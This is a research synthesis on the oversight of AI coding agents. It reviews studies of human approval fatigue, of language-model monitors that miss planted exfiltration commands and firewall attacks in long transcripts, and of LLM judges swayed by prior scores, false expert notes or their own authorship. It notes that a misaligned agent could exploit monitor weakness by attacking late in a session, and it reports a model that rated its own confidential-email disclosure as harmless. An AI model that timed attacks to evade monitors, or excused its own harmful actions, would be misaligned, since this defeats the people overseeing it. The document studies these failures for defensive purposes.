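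Anthropic was testing its own product and explaining why it had made that product the default. The software developer Simon Willison recalls that Cat Wu of Anthropic had said a month earlier that, with auto mode on, the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic also doesn't explain how it picked the dangerous commands, and commands that closely matched the monitor's rules would have made the monitor look better. This matters more for the monitor's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%, since clearly dangerous commands ought to be easy for people to recognize too.

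Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This comparison supports the experiment only weakly, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each.

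None of this shows that the monitor is better than a person who reads every command carefully. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that the feature would arguably leave such a person worse off. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People do much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed the actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of these seven and only 5.9% of the actions that the task required, for a d′ of about 1.8.

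These participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because their session was short, because violations were common, or because each prompt described the action in plain language. Frequent violations alone don't seem to be enough to make people catch them. In another group, a model approved eight of the required actions itself, so seven of the ten remaining prompts were violations, but participants blocked only 53.9% of those violations.

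### After a visible failure

A stronger test of whether good work makes people check less would vary what the agent had just done. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this. Its 36 participants used a coding agent on six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three.

In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. Code with a silent defect was wrong but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing it over. In a billing task, for example, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. The order of the three kinds of task varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds.

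Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They fixed the defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Taken at face value, this means a single success was enough to undo the caution the failure had caused.

However, the samples are very small, since the 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. Even if every task counted as independent evidence, the true rate could lie between 29% and 71% for the 24 tasks and between 0.2% and 41% for the 11, so the ranges overlap. A test that allowed for repeated tasks by the same person gave p = 0.046, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Skill could also have affected the result, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. If the group of six included a few weaker programmers, the difference would have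 looked larger.

The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling task, where the agent merged classes that ran back to back. The difference between the two sequences remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's average (p = 0.020), but that adjustment relies heavily on the two tasks that appeared in both sequences.

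The rate of 1 in 11, or 9%, is also surprisingly low. When the silent defect came before that round's visible failure, participants fixed about 39%. If a failure makes people more careful and the effect then wears off, the rate should fall back to roughly that level. Either the correct task left people less careful than they were at the start, or the low figure is partly chance. The 39% is an imperfect baseline, because by the second round everyone had seen at least one visible failure.

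The passage of time might also explain the result. The task the agent did correctly put several minutes between the failure and the silent defect, and a break of the same length might have reduced people's caution just as much. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

The evidence on confidence is stronger because it draws on all the silent defects. Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met the requirements, and they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. If asked whether they needed help, they would usually have said that everything was fine.

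Most of them had done some checking, too. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

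In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In the billing task, testing a charge and an equal refund together would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed it. A company that counted how often its engineers tested the agent's code would have recorded most of these tasks as properly supervised.

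After the first round, participants learned how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They still made extra checks in about the same share of tasks (92% and 91%), but they understood the results better, and their checks appeared to be better targeted. One participant who had failed a task without realizing it began to suspect traps in the questions. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Confidence barely changed, so the feedback seems to have improved people's checking without making them better at judging when it had failed.

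### What users approve, refuse and interrupt

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; earlier in 2026 it reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment is more informative because the right answer to the swapped prompt was known.

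Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its commands. So the same users who approve nearly every command are still judging the agent's work. But the gap overstates the difference in attention, because users often reject a plan just because they want the job done another way, and they have no reason to object to most harmless commands.

Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, which may reveal little even to someone who reads it closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. The paper found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging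 files. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these and had approved an uninformative prompt in 31; some reports involved both. An uninformative prompt can cause a user to miss a violation on the first day as easily as after a long run of good behavior.

Many people turn off the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

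Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the clearest data on how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more often over a similar range of experience, going from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

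Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes from these data that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing.

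The rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that its default settings push new users toward approving each action. Long-term users may also differ from new ones because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before their 750th session.

The interruption rate per turn can also rise without users supervising more closely. Suppose a new user's turns contain 20 actions each and an experienced user's contain 40. Interrupting 5% of the shorter turns means one interruption per 400 actions, while interrupting 9% of the longer ones means one per 444. The experienced user would then interrupt slightly less often per action.

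The most common reason for interrupting an agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions therefore don't mainly concern danger, and an experienced user might be quick to stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction but still overlook a credential leak. Anthropic suggests that experience may sharpen people's instincts for when to step in. However, Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and fixing silent defects, though skill in Python did make a difference.

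### Trust, habit, fatigue or a better use of time

What Anthropic calls approval fatigue can come from trust in the agent, from habit or from actual tiredness.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found evidence of all three. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may not have noticed a change in themselves.

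The second answer comes closest to describing an effect of the agent's record. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But people may believe they checked less because the agent was reliable when boredom or a deadline had more to do with it. None of these experiments switched people to an unfamiliar agent partway through, which would have shown whether their attention returned.

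People can also check less out of habit, without having formed any opinion of the agent. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about worrying over permissions at first, then seeing similar requests again and again: "So after that, I stopped caring". The researchers warn developers against software that learns what to allow from past approvals, since a long run of approvals may only mean that the user was in a hurry. Such software would keep allowing what the user had approved without paying attention.

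As for fatigue, 42% of the practitioners said they sometimes skimmed or skipped an agent's written reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request for approval uses up some of a person's limited attention, so a system that asks more often can be less safe. The drop in Anthropic's experiment fits this argument, but the low catch rate early in sessions does not, unless the testers were already tired when they started.

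The number of prompts may not be the main problem. Yan had a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the violations they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps they felt the rules already protected them. But the sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, which is hardly long enough for fatigue to set in. The comparison is uneven too, because this group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to decide case by case.

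Loss of skill may matter more than tiredness within a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who hand over their work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to check it. A break wouldn't help a reviewer who no longer understands the code. Their argument is based largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and the usage data from Claude Code can't confirm it.

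Checking less can also be sensible, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, approving file searches without checking them adds little risk.

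Anthropic's experiment casts doubt on how well selective checking works in practice, because the testers approved most of the commands that such checking should have caught. But the testers had nothing to lose. A participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues felt there was no need for much effort because "these tasks felt low stakes". People might be more selective on their own machines, but a test in which mistakes have no consequences can't measure how much more.

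People who miss most problems also gain less from reading each call. In the earlier example, reading was worthwhile for an engineer who caught 80% of leaks if more than one call in 16,000 was a leak. For an engineer who caught only 5%, as the testers did late in a session, more than one call in 1,000 would have to be a leak. So it can be reasonable to stop approving every step by hand, especially if a monitor takes over the job, even when people miss so much because they have stopped concentrating.

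Whether supervisors can step in when needed instead of approving each action depends on how quickly the harm happens. An engineer who sees the coding agent rewriting the wrong part of the payment service can stop it and restore the old version. But if call 401 sends credentials outside the company, they have probably already left by the time the engineer sees it running. A person or an automated check has to review actions like that before they run, even if the previous 400 went well.

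## Do language-model monitors miss more when a violation follows a long harmless stretch?

A company whose engineers no longer read all of an agent's commands can have a language model, which doesn't get bored, read the whole transcript. Leading models of early 2026 missed far more violations when the transcript also contained hundreds of thousands of words of harmless work. Much of this decline seems to come from the difficulty of reading long text. It is less clear whether the agent's good behavior itself also made the monitors less likely to flag a violation.

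### Tokens and context length

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three-quarters of a word in ordinary English, so 800,000 tokens is about 600,000 words, slightly more than *War and Peace*. The context length is the number of tokens available to a model when it answers, and the context window is the maximum it can handle.

An agent's transcript grows quickly because it includes the files the agent opens and the output of its commands. If each of the coding agent's calls added 2,000 tokens, the transcript would reach 800,000 tokens just before the leak at call 401. Martin and Roger (2026) note in *Classifier Context Rot* that monitors of coding agents often have to classify transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

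A transcript can fit in the context window and still be too long for the model to read reliably. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as finding one piece of writing advice in a large collection of essays. The models did worse as the surrounding text grew, even though the task stayed the same. Performance fell faster when the question had less in common with the passage that answered it. Passages that resembled the answer but were wrong also hurt performance more in longer texts.

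Both problems could affect a monitor looking for the credential leak. The monitor's instructions describe harm in general terms, while the leak is a line of code. The agent's 30 harmless network requests also look much like the dangerous one.

### A planted command and a padded attack

Martin and Roger, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, tested monitors in two ways. In the first, they added a harmful command to one of the agent's tool calls in an otherwise clean transcript of real Claude Code work. The command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script from the internet. These attacks were obvious to anyone who read the line containing the command.

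The second test used transcripts of an AI maliciously disabling a firewall, taken from MonitorBench, a collection for testing monitors. These attacks are subtler than the planted commands. Martin and Roger added clean Claude Code transcripts either before each attack transcript or both before and after it.

They used GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google as monitors, with different amounts of reasoning. The instructions, which resembled those Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the work is finished, listed the kinds of harm to look for and asked the monitor to be suspicious but balanced. The monitor had to begin its reply with a verdict on the whole transcript, so a model without extended reasoning had to decide on a verdict as soon as it finished reading. A model with extended reasoning could first review the transcript in writing.

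Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure the false-alarm rate more precisely, so one model might have been much stricter than another. Comparisons of the same model on transcripts of different lengths are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models.

### How many more attacks the monitors missed

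When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded the firewall attack, the monitors missed it 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The planted commands also became much harder to find in long transcripts, and no monitor caught all of them.

These multiples measure how much the miss rate rises, so a monitor with a large multiple can still catch most attacks. For example, a monitor that misses 1% of attacks in short transcripts would miss 30% after a thirtyfold increase. A monitor that already misses 40% could have a multiple of at most 2.5, because it can't miss more than 100%.

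Detection was worst when the attack was in the middle of the transcript. In one test of the firewall attacks, the catch rate for the model without extended reasoning fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens of harmless work came before the attack and 100,000 came after it. The catch rate for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell relative to short transcripts, but by much less. Detection of the planted commands followed the same pattern, and the effect was again stronger without extended reasoning.

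More reasoning usually raised the catch rate. But a larger reasoning budget didn't raise GPT-5.4's catch rate when the padding came before the firewall attack, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget.

These results make it hard to tell whether the monitors lost sensitivity or raised their threshold for flagging, because false alarms were already rare. But a longer transcript contains more harmless acts that might look suspicious, so a monitor that examined each act equally well should, if anything, flag long transcripts more often.

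Martin and Roger point out that a misaligned agent could exploit this weakness by waiting until late in a session to attack. The agent would be more likely to escape detection even if the monitor gave it no credit for its earlier conduct.

### Checking more often, reminders and fine-tuning

Martin and Roger also ran the monitor at several points in an episode, each time on the transcript from the beginning up to one of the agent's actions. More frequent checks could raise the catch rate, because a harmful act was more likely to be recent when the monitor gave its verdict. Part of the gain may also come from giving the monitor several chances to notice the same act.

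More frequent checks steeply increase the number of tokens a monitor must process if it rereads everything each time. For 400 calls of 2,000 tokens each, a single check at the end processes 800,000 tokens. Checking after every twentieth call processes 8.4 million in total, and checking after every call about 160 million, unless the monitor can reuse its earlier computation. Each extra check is also another chance for a false alarm.

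In the other remedies, the monitor still read the whole transcript in one pass. In one, Martin and Roger followed every tool call with a reminder to look for malicious actions. In another, they fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. One set of examples was genuine transcripts with harmful commands planted in them. The other was artificial business records, such as a log of spending approvals, together with a policy stating which employees needed approval for which transactions.

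| Remedy | Planted commands | Firewall attacks in padded transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder after every tool call | Higher catch rate | No help with 300,000 tokens on each side |
| Fine-tuning on planted commands | Large improvement | No statistically significant improvement |
| Fine-tuning on business records | Small improvement | Worse performance |

The fine-tuning on planted commands may only have taught the model to notice an out-of-place command. Martin and Roger tried to make the business records more varied, but that didn't help either. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older model, at a context length of 65,000 tokens, so other training might work better on newer models. They tested only attacks confined to a short stretch of the transcript, and attacks spread over a whole episode could be even harder to detect.

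### Did the monitors trust the agent?

Martin and Roger's padding lengthened the transcript, gave the agent a longer clean record and made the violation a smaller share of the acts the monitor read. Because these changes happened together, the rise in misses alone can't show which of them mattered. The effect of position and the success of some of the remedies offer better clues.

If a monitor came to trust the agent more with each harmless act it read, it should find a violation hardest to catch at the end, after the longest clean record. If its trust instead came from an overall impression of the transcript, the violation's position shouldn't matter much, because every version would contain the same amount of good behavior. A violation in the middle shouldn't be the hardest to catch in either case.

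Difficulty with long text explains that result more naturally. *CORVUS* (2026), a proposal for keeping coding agents' transcripts shorter, cites earlier research showing that language models often underuse information in the middle of long prompts. But Chroma found no notable difference between the 11 positions it tried in its retrieval task.

Martin and Roger got better evidence by cutting a transcript short. The models could identify a planted command if the transcript ended immediately after it, even with all the earlier good behavior still included, so a long clean record did not stop them from recognizing the danger. They missed the command when more text followed. A monitor might also give an agent credit for good behavior after a violation, but that would be different from losing vigilance before it.

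The reminders also suggest that the monitors failed to notice the planted commands rather than excusing them, since a reminder leaves the agent's record intact and makes the transcript slightly longer. But an instruction to look for malicious actions might make a monitor more suspicious and lower its threshold for flagging commands, which would raise the catch rate even if trust had been the problem.

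Trust remains a more plausible explanation for the missed firewall attacks. Misses rose even when all the padding came before the attack, and reminders did not solve the problem when padding came both before and after it. People tend to use a good record to excuse ambiguous acts more than blatant ones, and changing a firewall may be easier to interpret as innocent than sending a user's data away. But Chroma's retrieval tests show that subtle evidence is also harder to find in long text for reasons unrelated to trust.

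### Padding that belongs to nobody

The two explanations make different predictions when the padding is long but isn't a record of anyone's behavior. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on short harmful texts embedded in harmless Wikipedia passages. As the total length increased from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average catch rate fell from 76% to 25%.

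An encyclopedia article about a river can't earn an agent any trust, so a large drop doesn't require a good record. Chen and colleagues also repeated the test on six of the classifiers with other kinds of padding, including real conversations between people and chatbots:

| Padding | Catch rate at about 250 words | Catch rate at about 32,000 words | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 79% | 29% | 50 |
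| Conversations | 69% | 27% | 41 |
| Computer code | 84% | 49% | 35 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 39% | 33 |

If harmless conduct made these classifiers more lenient, padding with conversations should have hurt detection more than padding with encyclopedia articles, but it did not. The last three rows use only about 50 harmful texts at each length, so the differences between kinds of padding could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that a good record has an extra effect.

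To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, where harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input, Chen and colleagues then filled the whole input with copies of the same harmful text. The catch rate fell from 85% to 68%, a loss of 18 points instead of 51. Length alone caused some of the original loss, and dilution seems to have caused most of it. The separation isn't perfect, because repeating a harmful text also gives the classifier more evidence that something is wrong.

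The researchers traced the loss to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each token it has read. When a classifier produced its verdict, the harmful text's share of attention was 3 to 5 times smaller in the longest inputs than in the shortest. Hiding the padding from the classifiers raised the average catch rate from 48% to 70%.

These tests also reveal more about the threshold than Martin and Roger's do, because Chen and colleagues report results for safe texts at each length. As texts got longer, the share of harmful texts caught by one classifier, Qwen3Guard on its strict setting, fell from 88% to 33%, while its false alarms fell from 15% to 5%. Its threshold for flagging a text rose, and it also became worse at telling harmful texts from safe ones, with d′ dropping from about 2.2 to 1.2. With a higher threshold alone, it would still have caught about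 70% of harmful texts.

Splitting the input into short pieces reversed much of the drop in detection. The classifiers checked each piece separately and flagged the whole input if any piece looked unsafe. On attacks that hide a harmful request in a long harmless text, this raised the six classifiers' average catch rate from 65% to 81%. Splitting helped even when the padding was Wikipedia text, which contains no record of an agent's behavior, so hiding such a record can't explain the improvement. An agent's transcript would not allow that conclusion, because splitting it would both shorten the text and hide most of the agent's record.

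*LongGuard* shows that long text can greatly reduce detection without any trust in an agent. It doesn't show that long text caused all of the reduction in the larger models, because its classifiers are small and 32,000 words is far less than the 800,000 tokens that Martin and Roger used.

*How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) compared relevant with irrelevant text in a code-auditing task. An agent using a small OpenAI model followed a set of written checks. It passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context, but only 3 of 10 with about 299,000, whether or not the added text was relevant. This is consistent with length causing the drop, though with ten runs in each group the drop could be chance (p = 0.07). Irrelevant text adds length without giving a monitor any record of the agent's behavior, whereas a sentence about the agent's past performance could describe a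 long record while adding almost no length.

### Some monitors hold up better than others

Not all monitors do worse on long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, with the key detail at the midpoint and more harmless work after it. In the condition where monitors did best on short transcripts, their average accuracy declined smoothly as the transcripts grew. The decline came from two older open-weight models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which lost up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points.

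The models' scores on short transcripts did not predict which ones would fail on long ones. The classifiers in *LongGuard* also varied widely. WildGuard caught 86% of harmful texts at the shortest length but almost none at 32,000 words, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell only from 84% to 69%.

The catch rate of Anthropic's auto-mode monitor stayed flat as sessions with human testers grew longer, but its task may have been easier than that of Martin and Roger's monitors. It gets a stripped-down transcript and checks actions as they come up, so a dangerous command is always recent. Martin and Roger's monitors had to find an act that could be anywhere in a complete log.

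Their figures come from tests of GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with particular instructions and attacks. There appears to be no published retest on models released after May 2026, and a newer model could be better at finding one line in a long log or fail in different places. A company that relies on a monitor therefore needs to test it on transcripts as long as its own agents produce, with violations at the beginning, middle and end.

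## Are language-model judges swayed by a favorable record?

A judge can learn of an agent's good record from an earlier score or a satisfied reviewer's short note, without reading a long transcript. Experiments in 2026 found that such context often changes a judge's verdict, even when it is irrelevant or false and the judge could have checked the facts. But most of these experiments gave the judge someone's opinion of the work, not information about the agent's earlier conduct. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a long clean record by itself makes a judge more lenient toward a violation.

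### An irrelevant earlier score

In some automated systems, a judge scores a piece of work, and work that scores too low is revised and scored again. The judge's input can still include the earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one.

The researchers used 20 tasks, such as summarizing a text or reviewing code, with one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the prompt, the researchers either gave no information about earlier attempts, stated that the answer was a revision, or stated this and added an attempt number and a prior score. They drew the prior score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was unrelated to the answer's quality.

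Across 185,271 valid evaluations, seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when shown a prior score than when shown no information about earlier attempts. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

This looks like the anchoring seen in people, but the size of the prior score sometimes made little difference. In one creative-writing task, the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100% with a prior score of either 1.0 or 3.9. The model may simply have treated any prior score, or the attempt number, as a sign that the answer had already failed once.

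Every prior score was below the pass mark, because work that passes doesn't come back for revision. The test therefore shows that judges can become harsher after an unfavorable verdict, but it doesn't show whether a favorable one makes them more lenient. In one summarization task, GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. If that trend continued up to a prior score of 5, the new score would be about 4.5, a little above the 4.2 the model gave with no information, but this estimate extrapolates from a single task.

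Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same summarization task to test a warning to disregard earlier scores. The warning removed the link between the size of the prior score and the new score, but not the overall drop, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Telling the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a company's compliance system, which people had labeled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. For 219 messages that were not compliant, they picked one of the two wrong labels and presented it as an earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, and 17 of the 167 verdicts that had been correct switched to the wrong label. If the researchers chose the labels at random, about half of the wrong labels were "compliant", so some of the switches were probably lenient errors, but the published results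 don't count those separately. The warning did help in this test. With it, accuracy was 74% whether or not the model saw the wrong label.

GPT-4.1 also corrected fewer of an earlier classifier's mistakes when it saw the wrong labels. Of 222 messages the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when it didn't see the label and 11% when it did.

### After a run of favorable verdicts

A judge that handles many items in one conversation sees its own earlier verdicts. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code were ready for production, comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. Each item appeared alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, with the answers 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. The earlier items did not come from one author, so the study tests the effect of a run of verdicts rather than of an actor's record.

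After mostly "yes" answers, the models were on average about 5 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" than with no history. Fifty earlier answers had about the same effect as five, so a judge wouldn't necessarily become more lenient with each approval. The shift was larger for items on which a model had wavered without a history. Judgments of clearly bad items hardly changed on average, but averaging over different histories could hide shifts in opposite directions.

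To isolate the effect of favorable verdicts, we need to compare mostly "yes" histories with evenly split ones of the same length. Temkit concludes that evenly split histories moved the models about 10 points toward "no", which would make the models look much more lenient after favorable histories by comparison. But under the paper's formula, the same figure means that the models said "no" less often. In a separate test of two models on code review, the probability of "yes" rose after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. Having any history may therefore have made these models more lenient, and it is unclear whether favorable verdicts added to that effect.

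*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) controlled for length more directly. Three open-weight models checked math solutions that people had verified as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. Earlier in the conversation, the model had either checked and repaired a different solution or completed an unrelated exchange of similar length.

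After the models had checked and repaired an earlier solution, their false alarm rate fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording of the instructions. Their threshold for reporting an error rose, but their ability to tell errors from correct work did not detectably change. With the main wording, the share of real errors they caught was 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than with no history.

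A clean record doesn't explain this leniency. One model, Ministral 3 14B, saw its false-alarm rate fall by 10 points when it had reported an error in the earlier solution, but the rate showed no clear change when it had found that solution correct. If clean work had made the model lenient, the pattern should have been the reverse. The drop was also an improvement, because the model had started out reporting errors in 69% of correct solutions.

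### A false note from an expert

A judge with tools should depend less on other people's opinions. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an agent left behind. In about 980 cases from five collections, the judges first decided on their own whether an agent had completed its task. They then judged the same work again with a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

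Brown and colleagues report that the false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. By their counts across all five collections, it overturned 38% for Claude Opus 4.7, the most affected judge, and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least affected. A weaker note, whose author admitted only skimming the transcript, still overturned about 11% on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

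The researchers used three language models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, to compare each judge's run with and without the note. These models sorted the failures as follows:

| Failure | What the judge did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Reached the right conclusion, then adopted the note's verdict | Confirmed that an agent had added all 200 customer records to a database, then failed the work because the expert had |
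| Hallucination | Invented evidence or a requirement that supported the note | Found nine files correctly sorted by size, then claimed that the agent had worked in the wrong folder |
| Under-investigation | Searched less and stopped at the first sign that the note was right | Accepted an analysis of 12 made-up employees without checking the real table of about 300,000 |

Over-trust accounted for 75% of the overturned verdicts for Opus 4.7 and 67% for Sonnet 4.6. These judges had examined and understood the evidence, so telling them to investigate more thoroughly would probably not have helped. Both Claude models were more likely to defer to the note when they investigated longer.

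The employee example shows that a favorable note can also reduce checking. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, discovered that the agent had ignored the real data, and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that the work met every requirement, the judge made 11 tool calls. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own sample data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

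Notes asserting failure usually changed more verdicts than notes asserting success. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that each kind of note overturned:

| Type of task | Good work failed after a note asserting failure | Bad work passed after a note asserting success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Work in a command-line terminal | 28% | 5% |
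| Fixing software issues | 21% | 36% |

These judges were therefore generally easier to turn against good work than to persuade to accept bad work. Software fixes, the tasks most like the coding agent's work on the payment service, were the exception. Brown and colleagues suggest that these transcripts often contained tests the agent had already passed, which made it harder to persuade a judge that good work had failed. Such tests could also make a favorable note about bad work more believable.

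Giving weight to an expert's verdict can be sensible. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a judge is right 76% of the time, about as often as Opus 4.7 without a note. If their mistakes are independent and they disagree on a pass-or-fail verdict, the expert is right about 74% of the time. But this argument is much weaker when the judge has decisive evidence, such as a count it made of all 200 records in the database.

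When Sonnet 4.6 was instructed not to defer to earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18% without the instruction. The instruction also made the note less likely to correct the judge when it had originally been wrong, from 30% of the time to 12%.

The experiment shows more about deference to a reviewer than about the effect of a clean record. The expert claimed to have examined the work the judge was assessing, whereas a clean record concerns other work. A judge that accepts the expert's verdict might therefore give much less weight to a statement that the agent completed 500 earlier tasks without a violation.

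### Famous names and the judge's own work

Judges may also respond to an author's reputation. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers, in which language models rated papers higher when they carried the names of top male authors and elite institutions than when they were anonymous. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model's ratings of a business model shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when the prompt said that someone famous, such as Elon Musk, backed it. These are halo effects, since the name is little or no evidence of the quality being rated.

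A judge's explanation may not reveal that a favorable record influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges most preferred answers labeled as coming from experts, followed by those labeled as coming from other people, and then those labeled as coming from language models. The judges almost never mentioned these labels when explaining their verdicts.

A different bias appears when a model judges something it has just done, as when a coding agent reviews its own changes before submitting them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues studied ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). Each model judged an action either in a fresh conversation, where the action was in the user's message, or in the conversation where the model appeared to have taken it. In the second case, the model rated the action in the same response or in its next turn.

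In one test, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of receiving a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. The decline came mainly from higher ratings for broken patches.

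The effect could be much larger for dangerous actions. In one setting, a model that had written an unsafe patch after reading malicious instructions hidden in the code was five times as likely to approve it. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after making the disclosure itself.

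Stating who wrote a patch had little effect. Telling a model that it was the author usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. In the tests with patches, the bias mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch, even if the conversation presented it as the judge's own earlier output. Having produced the patch seems to have mattered more than being told who wrote it.

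Self-attribution differs from credit for a good record. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, not episodes with many turns, so the models had no long run of good behavior to consider. If the engineer asked the coding agent whether call 401 had been safe, the agent might excuse the leak even if that call had been its first action. A fresh copy of the same model might judge the leak more accurately if given the transcript in a user's message.

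### Does a good past change what a model expects?

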